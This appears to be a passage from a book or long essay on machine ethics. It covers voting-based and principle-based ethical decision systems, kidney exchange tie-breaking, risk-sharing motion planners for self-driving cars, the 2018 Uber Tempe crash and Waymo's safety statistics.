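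A nurse can read a principle like this and object to it, which is an advantage over learned weights that nobody can interpret. But MedEthEx was a proof of concept, and nobody tested it with users in a clinic. The method also depends on who supplies the numbers. The two patients in the table differ only in their autonomy scores, so whoever decides that fear and misunderstanding make a refusal a −1 instead of a −3 has already made most of the moral judgement. The two cases also don't settle how to treat a patient at −2. More cases would narrow that gap, provided the ethicists agreed about them.

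### A vote by 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, replaced the ethicists with the public. They used 18.25 million choices that 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website. Their system works in four steps:

1. It describes each outcome by 23 features. These include whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of each of 20 character types there are.
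2. For each voter, it estimates the weight on each feature that best explains that person's choices. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. If two outcomes have equal scores, the voter has a 50% chance of choosing either. If one is ahead by 1 point, the chance of choosing it is 84%.
3. It averages the weights of all the voters.
4. When the car faces a new dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

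The third step saves time, because a car about to crash can't run 1.3 million separate models. But averaging can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose three voters each give 1 point for saving an adult. Two of them also give 1 point for saving a child, and the third gives 5. The car can save either two adults or one child. The first two voters prefer to save the adults, by 2 points to 1, so the adults would win a majority vote. But the average score for the child is 7/3, or about 2.3, which is more than the adults' 2, so the system saves the child.

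The third voter may not feel more strongly than the others. This model gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently, so someone who always saves the child has more influence than someone who hesitates. Weighting voters this way may be reasonable, but it needs justification.

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. The learned weights led to the same choice as the true ones 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons from each voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. The Moral Machine's users made only about 14 comparisons each, so many of their individual models are probably poor. Kim and colleagues later improved the predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another.

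The researchers could test only the averaging on the real data. It gave the same answer as a much slower calculation using the separate models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten, so averaging loses little accuracy. But both calculations use the same clicks, so the test can't detect distortion from the missing option of equal treatment or show that either answer was morally right.

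The researchers intend the vote only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle it. A related project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, seems a better use of the method because its voters know the work and live with the results, unlike most people who played the Moral Machine. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees helped decide which organisations should receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

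*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on this system and looks for ways of combining preferences that come as close as possible to an approximate ethical principle. Researchers could then test the result against that principle. However, somebody would have to choose it, and Noothigattu and colleagues turned to voting because people can't agree on one.

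### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. Kidney exchanges let such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes two or more sets tie. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but one will be left out, and ordinary software chooses which one arbitrarily.

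Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the public how to choose who gets a kidney. First, 100 people recruited online each named four characteristics that should affect the choice and four that should not. Age was the most common answer for what should count, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, though the instructions had used it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, came second, and general health came third.

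The researchers combined these three characteristics into eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, was otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer, and before falling ill had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. Another 289 people then chose which patient in each of the 28 possible pairs should get a single kidney.

The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It assumes that

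chance of preferring A to B = (score of A) / (score of A + score of B).

With invented scores of 4 and 1, people prefer the first patient with a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The real scores of the top two patients were 1 and 0.236, which gives about 81%. (This is the formula behind the "value of life" in the driving experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues, written in a different form.)

Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the kidney study for using patients' scores as measures of benefit to society. A score of 4 against 1 doesn't mean that the first patient's life is worth four times as much. If 90% of people would put a young patient before an old one, the scores differ by a factor of nine, even if they all think the choice is close.

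The mistake could lead to deaths if the scores determined how many transplants took place. A swap that saved two patients with scores of 4 and 1 would total 5 and be chosen over one that saved four patients with scores of 1 each. Freedman and colleagues prevent this by running the algorithm twice. The first run ignores the scores and finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second finds the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that achieve that number.

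In 20 simulations of five years each, about 61.7% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every type of patient had about the same chance without the scores, but with them the algorithm matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all of the difference fell on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, who can only receive a kidney from a type O donor. So even a rule that only breaks ties can greatly reduce the chances of some patients who are already hard to match.

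Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) hardly changed the results. This partly answers the criticism from Noothigattu and colleagues, because the exact size of a score matters little when it only breaks ties. But the order then matters a great deal, and it depends on how the scores are built. The scores used in the simulations ranked a 30-year-old light drinker who has had skin cancer second and an otherwise healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker third. When the researchers built the scores from separate weights for age, drinking and health, these two swapped places.

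Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They would first involve patients, donors and surgeons, and give whoever makes the judgements expert advice, for example on the outlook after skin cancer. Leaving race out of the descriptions kept the algorithm from learning to use it directly, but the researchers accept that subtler biases could remain.

A single score may also be unable to represent how people think. Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed people about kidney allocation. Participants used various shortcuts to simplify their decisions, and some changed their minds or lacked confidence in their answers. A Bradley-Terry score treats all of this as random variation.

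### Advice for one patient

METHAD, a program that Meier and colleagues presented in 2022, gives advice on ethical problems in hospitals, such as whether to treat a patient who objects. A user answers questions about the case, and the answers set the starting values in a network of linked factors. A strong refusal might push the recommendation towards stopping treatment, while a good chance of recovery might push it the other way. These influences pass through the network until it produces a number showing how strongly to recommend the treatment.

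The designers used a search procedure to help set the strengths of the links. It tried many combinations, keeping and varying those that brought the program's recommendations closest to ethicists' verdicts on a set of training cases. The designers then compared the program's advice with the ethicists' on cases not used in training.

Such a test measures agreement with one group of ethicists, and others might have judged the cases differently. METHAD also starts only after someone has turned a bedside conversation into answers on a form. It covers beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy but leaves out justice, so it could advise whether a patient would benefit from an intensive care bed, but not which of two patients should get it.

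When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, but they can be wrong. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate the patient's wishes from what similar people say they would want. Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested a personalised version, in which a language model would learn from the patient's own writing.

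These proposals have a clearer aim than METHAD because they are meant to predict what one person would choose, not what is right. Researchers could test them fairly well by asking healthy people what they would choose in imaginary illnesses and comparing their answers with the predictions. The test would be less convincing for real illness, because people may change their minds once they are sick.

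Suppose 80% of people of a patient's age and background would refuse a ventilator. Withholding it from all of them would be wrong for one patient in five, and the error would be most likely for patients with unusual beliefs. A model personalised using the patient's own writing might do better, but a diary written at 30 may be a poor guide to what someone wants at 70. Even an accurate prediction isn't consent, so it would make more sense to give it to the relatives as evidence than to let software act on it.

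### When a majority goes round in circles

Suppose three members of a hospital committee must decide what a reminder robot does when a patient refuses a tablet. The robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient later or call a nurse.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Accept | Remind | Call |
| Ben | Remind | Call | Accept |
| Carla | Call | Accept | Remind |

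Anna and Carla prefer accepting to reminding, Anna and Ben prefer reminding to calling, and Ben and Carla prefer calling to accepting. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each member's ranking is consistent. If the committee votes first between accepting and reminding, and then between the winner and calling, calling a nurse wins. A chair who wanted a different result could get it by changing the order of the votes.

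In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that a cleverer voting method can't remove every problem of this kind. It concerns methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow proved that no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
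- No single member's preferences always prevail.

Many voting methods break the second condition. In the Borda count, each option gets more points the higher a voter ranks it. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five options, u, v, w, x and y. Half of the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w and the other half y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, x averages 3 points and y only 2.5, so x wins. Removing u and v changes the winner, even though every voter ranks them below x. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the remaining three options, y averages 1.5 and x only 1. A car using this method could change its choice between two paths because a third, which was nobody's first choice, had become blocked.

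Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three options and people might hold any combination of rankings, so it doesn't show that collective decisions are impossible or always unfair. With two options, a majority vote can't produce a cycle. With more, people's rankings are often less varied than the theorem assumes. In the earlier example of the town choosing a passing distance, each resident preferred distances closer to their favourite. The middle distance then never loses a head-to-head vote, because at least half of the voters have a favourite at or below it and at least half have one at or above it, so there is no cycle.

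Arrow's result is about rankings, so a method that also uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid it, but that method has to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. The averaged voting system avoids the problem similarly, by giving every outcome a single score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, within their model, the Borda count and many other common methods all accept the highest-scoring outcome as a winner, and that removing other options doesn't change a Borda winner.

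Averaging makes the system consistent, but the voters still disagree. If Anna, Ben and Carla each gave their choices 2, 1 and 0 points, all three options would average 1 point. If Carla's first choice got 3 points instead, calling a nurse would win, and a person looking only at the average would see a clear winner but not the cycle in the voters' preferences. Designers should therefore keep the individual models and check how divided the voters are. Arrow's theorem applies only to the last of Seth Baum's three choices, how to combine people's views, and shows that combining them requires giving something up.

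### Whether to build moral machines

van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone should be building machines to make moral decisions. They are concerned with "artificial moral agents", machines that reason about right and wrong without a person's input at the time. They want a moratorium on selling any robot said to have this ability, and their main argument is that safety is enough. A lift door can injure someone, but engineers solved that problem with a sensor, not by teaching the door ethics.

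They also distinguish between working where moral questions arise and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home has to be gentle and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example, Corti, is software that monitors emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and reports them to the operator, who still makes the decision.

Formosa and Ryan reply that some machines can't avoid moral choices by being safe. They describe three kinds of case:

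- The machine could allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river.
- It has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

They think a machine may need to make the moral judgement itself in such cases if referring the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or inappropriate. This never happens with a toaster, but it may happen with a car in an emergency.

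van Wynsberghe and Robbins would deal with unpredictable machines by restricting where they work. Nobody knows what move the Go-playing program AlphaGo will make next, but the worst it can do is lose a game. Robbins has since suggested something similar for driverless cars, with special zones that keep out pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that a car could still break down in front of another inside the zone, and that everyone outside it would remain at the mercy of human drivers, who may be more dangerous.

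The two sides also disagree about whether a machine could be morally better than a person. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that calling a machine morally better assumes a standard of moral truth that nobody has established, and they worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan think a car could do better than a driver in an emergency because it has time to take moral considerations into account, while the driver reacts by instinct. They take the loss of skill seriously, but see it as a reason to limit which decisions people hand over.

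Part of the dispute is about what counts as a moral machine. Formosa and Ryan would include even a simple car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller group because it is programmed to maximise happiness. But a car given the same swerving rule without any mention of happiness would hit the same people, so only the rule and who chose it matter to the pedestrians.

Formosa and Ryan are right that safety doesn't settle every case, since a robot designed only for safety might insist on every tablet even when a competent patient refuses. Someone has to choose between safety and autonomy in such cases, but it doesn't have to be the machine. A hospital could decide in advance that a competent patient's refusal stands, and the robot would only have to follow that rule. The argument for letting a machine weigh values itself is stronger when situations vary too much for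 such a rule and there is no time to ask anyone, as in some emergencies on the road.

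## Simulated driving and the sharing of risk

A hospital can write its rule about refused tablets in advance, but nobody can list every position that a car, a cyclist and an oncoming lorry might be in. Engineers therefore write software that scores each possible path and steers along the best one. Before the car drives near anyone, they can run this software through thousands of simulated situations and count who gets hurt, to see how a moral choice affects other people.

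### A bus on a bridge

When Goodall wrote *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), he knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should behave when it can't avoid a crash. He argued that the question would still matter with better sensors, despite the objection he expected from critics, because a distracted lorry driver can run into even a perfect car waiting in a queue at traffic lights.

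In Goodall's main example, a bus veers into the path of a self-driving car on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus moves back into its own lane. Goodall suggested scoring each path by multiplying the severity of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He thought estimating the probabilities would be the hardest part technically and rating the severities would be the hardest part morally.

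Some invented severities, from 0 to 1, show why. For the car's only occupant, driving off the bridge scores 0.9 and the head-on crash with the bus scores 0.5. Squeezing past has a 90% chance of ending in a crash of severity 0.8, so it scores 0.72. The head-on crash has the lowest score, so the car hits the bus. Now suppose the bus, moving exactly as before, carries ten people, and either collision would injure each of them with a severity of 0.1. If the software counts their injuries too, the head-on crash scores 1.5 and squeezing past scores 1.62. Driving off the bridge still scores 0.9, so the car does that instead.

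Minimising injuries can also be unfair. Goodall pointed out that a car programmed to do this might hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which penalises the rider who took care. He wanted developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists to first agree on open rules, such as giving priority to protecting vulnerable people. Under his proposal, the car would brake and evade in situations the rules didn't cover.

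### How a planner chooses a path

The part of the software that decides where the car goes next is called a motion planner, and it works all the time, not only before a crash. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one that repeats these steps many times during a trip:

1. It generates many candidate paths from the car's current position, each with its own steering and speed.
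2. It predicts what everyone else will do. A neural network gives each road user a most likely path, with a spread of probability around it.
3. It scores each candidate path by adding up costs for risk, delay and discomfort.
4. It starts along the cheapest path, then begins again with new sensor readings.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. The severity depends largely on how much the crash changes a vehicle's speed. In a head-on collision, that change is the closing speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of the combined mass. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne lorry collide head-on, each travelling at 10 metres per second, the car's speed changes by about 18 metres per second and the lorry's by less than 2. A formula based on American crash records converts this change into a probability of at least serious injury, with separate versions for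 people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The formula ignores age and gender, in line with official ethics guidelines.

Several parts of the score depend on moral judgments. Geisslinger and colleagues didn't want to rank death against lifelong disability, so a crash certain to cause a serious injury scores as high as one certain to kill. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give delay, which determines how much danger the car will accept to save its passengers a minute. The most visible choice is how to combine the risks to different people.

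### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist. Path A stays close to the cyclist, and path B moves out towards oncoming traffic. The risks below are invented, and much higher than on a normal trip.

| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Path A** | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| **Path B** | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

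A planner that minimises total risk picks A. One that protects whoever faces the highest risk picks B, and so does one that tries to make the risks equal. A selfish planner, which counts only the passenger's risk, also picks A, so on this road a passenger couldn't tell a selfish car from one that gives everyone's risk equal weight.

A small change in the weights can change the planner's choice. If it minimises the total but gives the cyclist's risk more than 1.25 times the weight of the passenger's, it switches to B.

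A planner that minimizes only the gap in risk can also choose badly. If a third path gave both people a risk of 0.09, the gap would be zero and the planner would choose that path, although both people would be safer on path B. Designers can avoid this by adding the total risk and the gap, but then they have to choose a weight for the gap. Any weight above one-seventh makes the car choose B over A. Even equal weights would give the gap seven times as much influence on this choice, because A and B differ by 0.07 in the gap and by 0.01 in total risk.

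### Five principles in one planner

Geisslinger and colleagues combine five principles. Three resemble the rules in the cyclist example: reduce the average risk, reduce the differences between people's risks, and give priority to the worst-off. However, their version of the last rule is based on the greatest possible harm, regardless of how likely it is, so a car following it would accept a likely minor crash to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible one.

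Under the responsibility principle, the planner gives less weight to the risk of someone who helped to cause the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. This is partly meant to stop pedestrians from running in front of cars that they know will brake. People in motor vehicles also carry a little responsibility however well they drive, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. This principle is probably the hardest to apply fairly because, as the researchers admit, a careless pedestrian differs morally from one who is running for their life, and the car may be unable to tell them apart.

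The last principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner rejects any path above this limit unless every path exceeds it, in which case it ignores delay and comfort and compares paths by risk alone. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), shows the effect of the limit on a simulated rural road. Without it, the car overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming lorry traffic, because the planner gave more weight to the delay than to the risk. With a limit of one ten-millionth on the risk scale, the car stayed behind the scooter.

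### Who gained and who lost

The researchers ran their planner through 2,000 scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner and a standard one that didn't consider risk. The table shows the dissertation's figures for the total harm in the simulated accidents, with each injury scored between 0 and 1. It also includes results for the planner when it followed only one principle.

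| Planner | Self-driving car | Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

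The combined planner roughly halved total harm compared with the standard planner, and every group benefited. But the selfish planner reduced total harm almost as much, so most of the improvement came from considering risk at all.

The selfish and combined planners differ in who gets hurt. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to vulnerable people by 56%, but raised harm to the car's own occupants by about 6% and to people in other vehicles by about a third. This resembles Goodall's helmet problem, since people protected by a car body bore more of the harm. The simulations produced few accidents, though, so a handful of crashes could account for some of these differences.

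The fairness principles added surprisingly little. A planner that only minimised average risk protected vulnerable people nearly as well as the combined planner and caused slightly less harm overall. Using the equality principle alone protected them best but left the car's occupants much worse off. Considering only the greatest possible harm was almost as bad as ignoring risk, presumably because this approach did not account for probability.

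A passenger would probably not notice the difference between the selfish and ethical planners. Geisslinger found that they usually chose nearly the same path, and that the differences became clear only over many scenarios. In some situations, however, the paths favoured by different principles were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A regulator could start with those situations to find out which principle a carmaker had chosen.

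Tightening the limit on acceptable risk lowered the combined planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but tightening it further raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulator, in which other road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the car. If the car slows down or stops, a simulated vehicle may hit it where a real driver would brake. For the same reason, the researchers could not test the responsibility principle, which is meant to change how people behave.

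### Risk from the other driver's seat

People around a self-driving car can't see the path it has planned. When it overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it may calculate little risk and still frighten that driver. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating risk only from the car's point of view and for setting no standard for how well the car should make progress.

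Their planner estimates each collision risk twice, once as the car sees it and once as the other road user would. The second estimate depends on how uncertain that person is about what the car will do. The planner looks two seconds ahead, and balances risk against keeping to the route and a target speed. The researchers gave it three settings:

- The egoistic setting counts only the risk from the car's viewpoint.
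- The altruistic setting counts only the risk from other road users' viewpoints.
- The collective setting takes the average of the two.

The simulations used 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges and 65 based on recordings from US Route 101. Each scenario ran seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two settings, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's movements.

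At one junction, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the altruistic and collective cars let that vehicle pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and joined behind them when they were less certain.

The collective car took on slightly more risk than the egoistic one and made other road users safer. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk of the three, because it put the car in considerable danger without making other people consistently much safer than the collective setting did. Complete self-sacrifice therefore looks like a poor rule even for someone who cares only about reducing total risk.

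The collective setting only slightly reduced the average distance the car travelled in each scenario. The ranges cover the three levels of uncertainty.

| Distance travelled (metres) | Egoistic | Collective | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 92.6 | 91.6–94.2 | 91.0–99.7 |
| T-junction | 52.3 | 51.7–52.0 | 46.4–51.2 |
| US Route 101 | 109.0 | 108.2–109.5 | 101.4–110.0 |

At T-junctions, the collective car covered at most about 1% less ground than the egoistic one, while the altruistic car covered up to 11% less. In merging traffic, the collective car got slightly further than the egoistic one unless other drivers were very uncertain about it. Given these results, a carmaker could hardly argue that considering other people would make its cars too slow, although passengers might still object to the extra risk.

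The risk estimates rest on some rough assumptions. The researchers set other people's uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. Within each run, they gave everyone around the car the same uncertainty, so they treated a driver who could see the car clearly the same as one who had it in a blind spot. They estimated severity with a simple model based on collision energy. The network that predicted other vehicles' movements often produced physically impossible results, which the researchers replaced with simpler predictions. Here too, the other vehicles never reacted to the car.

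### What a simulator can't settle

A simulation can show the consequences of a set of weights, but not which weights are right. Geisslinger and colleagues gave their principles equal weights in the original paper, and the dissertation took its weights from an experiment on people's preferences. They say that all road users should eventually agree on the values, but also suggest that countries or even individuals might want different ones. Letting individuals choose their own weights would reintroduce the ethical knob, and the pedestrian's objection would apply again. The even split in the collective setting is also a choice, and a parent cycling with a child might want the car to take on more than half of the concern.

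Agreeing on principles may not be enough either. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objects that the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The two paths past the cyclist show such a conflict. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but whoever set the weights has decided which principle takes priority.

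On a real road, the planner depends on what the car's system detects. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, explains that sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, which puts children at a disadvantage, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Current systems also can't always count the people in front of them. A planner that weighs everyone equally can still treat children unfairly, because it can't account for a child the system hasn't detected. The Munich university that developed the ethical planner said in February 2023 that it had tested the software only in simulations and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

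Some driving systems may have no weight to set. In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, and its priorities come from its training examples and whatever its designers reward. Goodall warned in 2014 that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in a complicated neural network, and that outsiders would discover it only from long-term crash trends. With no cyclist weight to ask for, a regulator could instead run the car through thousands of simulated junctions and count who gets hurt, provided the simulated images were realistic enough for the network to drive as it would on a street.

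## What self-driving cars on the road show

A regulator can count simulated injuries before a self-driving car reaches the street. Most of what outsiders know about these cars on real roads comes after their release, from crash investigations, recalls, company documents and safety statistics. Most of these records show that the maker chose how much risk to accept and a regulator reacted after something went wrong.

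### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The table shortens the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

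| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
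| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from what that kind of object usually does. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The sensors tracked a woman walking steadily across the road for more than five seconds, but the software repeatedly discarded the positions that showed she was crossing.

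Recognising her as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because Uber's software didn't treat crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians unless they were near a marked crossing. It could still have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

When the software finally detected the emergency, it waited one second before responding. Uber had programmed this pause for any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the force of gravity. The pause gave the software time to check that the danger was real, and the employee time to take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

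Uber had designed the car to brake hard after the pause only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have softened the impact. The employee grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

### Which of these were value choices

The Uber car's confusion between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object was mainly an engineering failure. Nobody at Uber wanted it, and better engineering could reduce it without making anyone else worse off.

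The one-second pause was a value choice, like setting a higher braking threshold. It reduced needless stops but increased the danger to anyone the car had correctly detected. Uber relied on the employee to guard against that danger. She could do so only if she was watching the road, yet the software did not warn her when the pause began.

The rule against braking to soften a crash is harder to defend. It treated a collision at 39 mph as no worse than one at 20 mph, although a pedestrian might survive only the slower one. Uber also let braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but even without the pause it had only 1.2 seconds left.

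The assumption about crossings involved both a technical problem and a choice about risk. Predicting where people will walk is a technical problem, but Uber knew that people cross away from crossings, because it trained its employees to watch for them. By testing the car anyway, Uber accepted more risk for people who cross where they shouldn't. The woman was breaking Arizona law and had drugs in her blood that may have impaired her judgement, but neither made her presence hard to foresee.

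Uber had also removed two safeguards. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The employee in Tempe was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

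The investigators named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. They put the person with the least control over the car's design first, though most of their findings were about Uber.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software treated crossing mid-road as a possible goal and kept an object's history when its classification changed. Uber had also removed the pause, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, left Volvo's system on and put two employees in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms. Uber had found a way to reduce both kinds of error, but its cars now drove no faster than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before.

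A case like this can explain how a death happened, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of such deaths. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, so a regulator looking only at those records would have had little reason to ask about pedestrians.

### Rolling stops and speed profiles

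Tesla and its customers set the trade-off together. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose driver-assistance software could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. It did this only at junctions where all traffic has to stop, on roads with low speed limits, when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, objected that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash, and Tesla disabled the feature with a software update.

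Many human drivers also roll slowly through empty junctions, and police can punish them one by one. Tesla had turned this habit into a written rule for thousands of cars. Sensors can miss people, so Tesla couldn't be sure that rolling through a seemingly empty junction would harm nobody. The regulator didn't have to decide how much risk was acceptable to save a few seconds, because traffic law had already settled that.

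Speed is less clear-cut. Tesla lets drivers choose a profile that sets how fast and how assertively the car drives. In October 2025, it brought back the "Mad Max" profile, which makes the car drive faster and change lanes more often than the other profiles do. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said the human driver was still fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

A speed profile affects how long everyone near the car has to react but, unlike the ethical knob, doesn't set whose life matters more. Tesla decides which profiles exist and the driver picks one, while pedestrians have no say in either decision. Holding the driver responsible gives pedestrians someone to blame, but only while the car has a driver.

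These everyday settings could matter more than better sensors. In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body for American insurers, estimated that automated cars would avoid only about a third of ordinary crashes if their only advantages over human drivers were perceiving more accurately and never becoming incapacitated. To prevent the rest, makers would have to program the cars to put safety before speed and convenience.

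### What companies write about

Company documents also indicate what makers think they are deciding. In *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Martins Martinho Bessa (2022) compared the academic literature on the ethics of self-driving cars with industry reports. Both prioritized safety and cybersecurity and accepted that the cars would not eliminate crashes. Trolley problems dominated the academic literature but were absent from the industry reports, though some reports alluded to extreme situations in which a crash is unavoidable.

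The companies seemed to favour designs with the lowest risk of legal liability. They relied on traffic rules, software that avoids collisions and quick investigations after a crash. They disagreed about how much authority to give remote operators, the staff who help a car from a distance.

Designing for low liability often protects the public, since a company that fears lawsuits has good reason to avoid hitting people. But it protects some people better than others. A company is more likely to pay damages for hitting a pedestrian on a marked crossing than one who steps out illegally, so it has a stronger reason to prepare for pedestrians on crossings. Such a strategy would least protect people like the woman in Tempe. The thesis doesn't show that any company reasons this way, though public reports may leave out what engineers discuss in private.

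### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs about 4,000 robotaxis and publishes more safety data than its competitors. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They also had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. At intersections, they had 15 collisions with other vehicles that caused injuries, while human drivers would have had about 404.

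Waymo did this analysis itself, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out. It compares its crashes with police records from the areas where it operates, excluding motorways, and counts a crash regardless of who was at fault. Because people don't report every crash, it applies a 32% correction to the human injury figures, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without the correction, the human rate would still be around four times Waymo's. The comparison can't adjust for some factors, such as the time of day, and it hardly ever snows in these cities.

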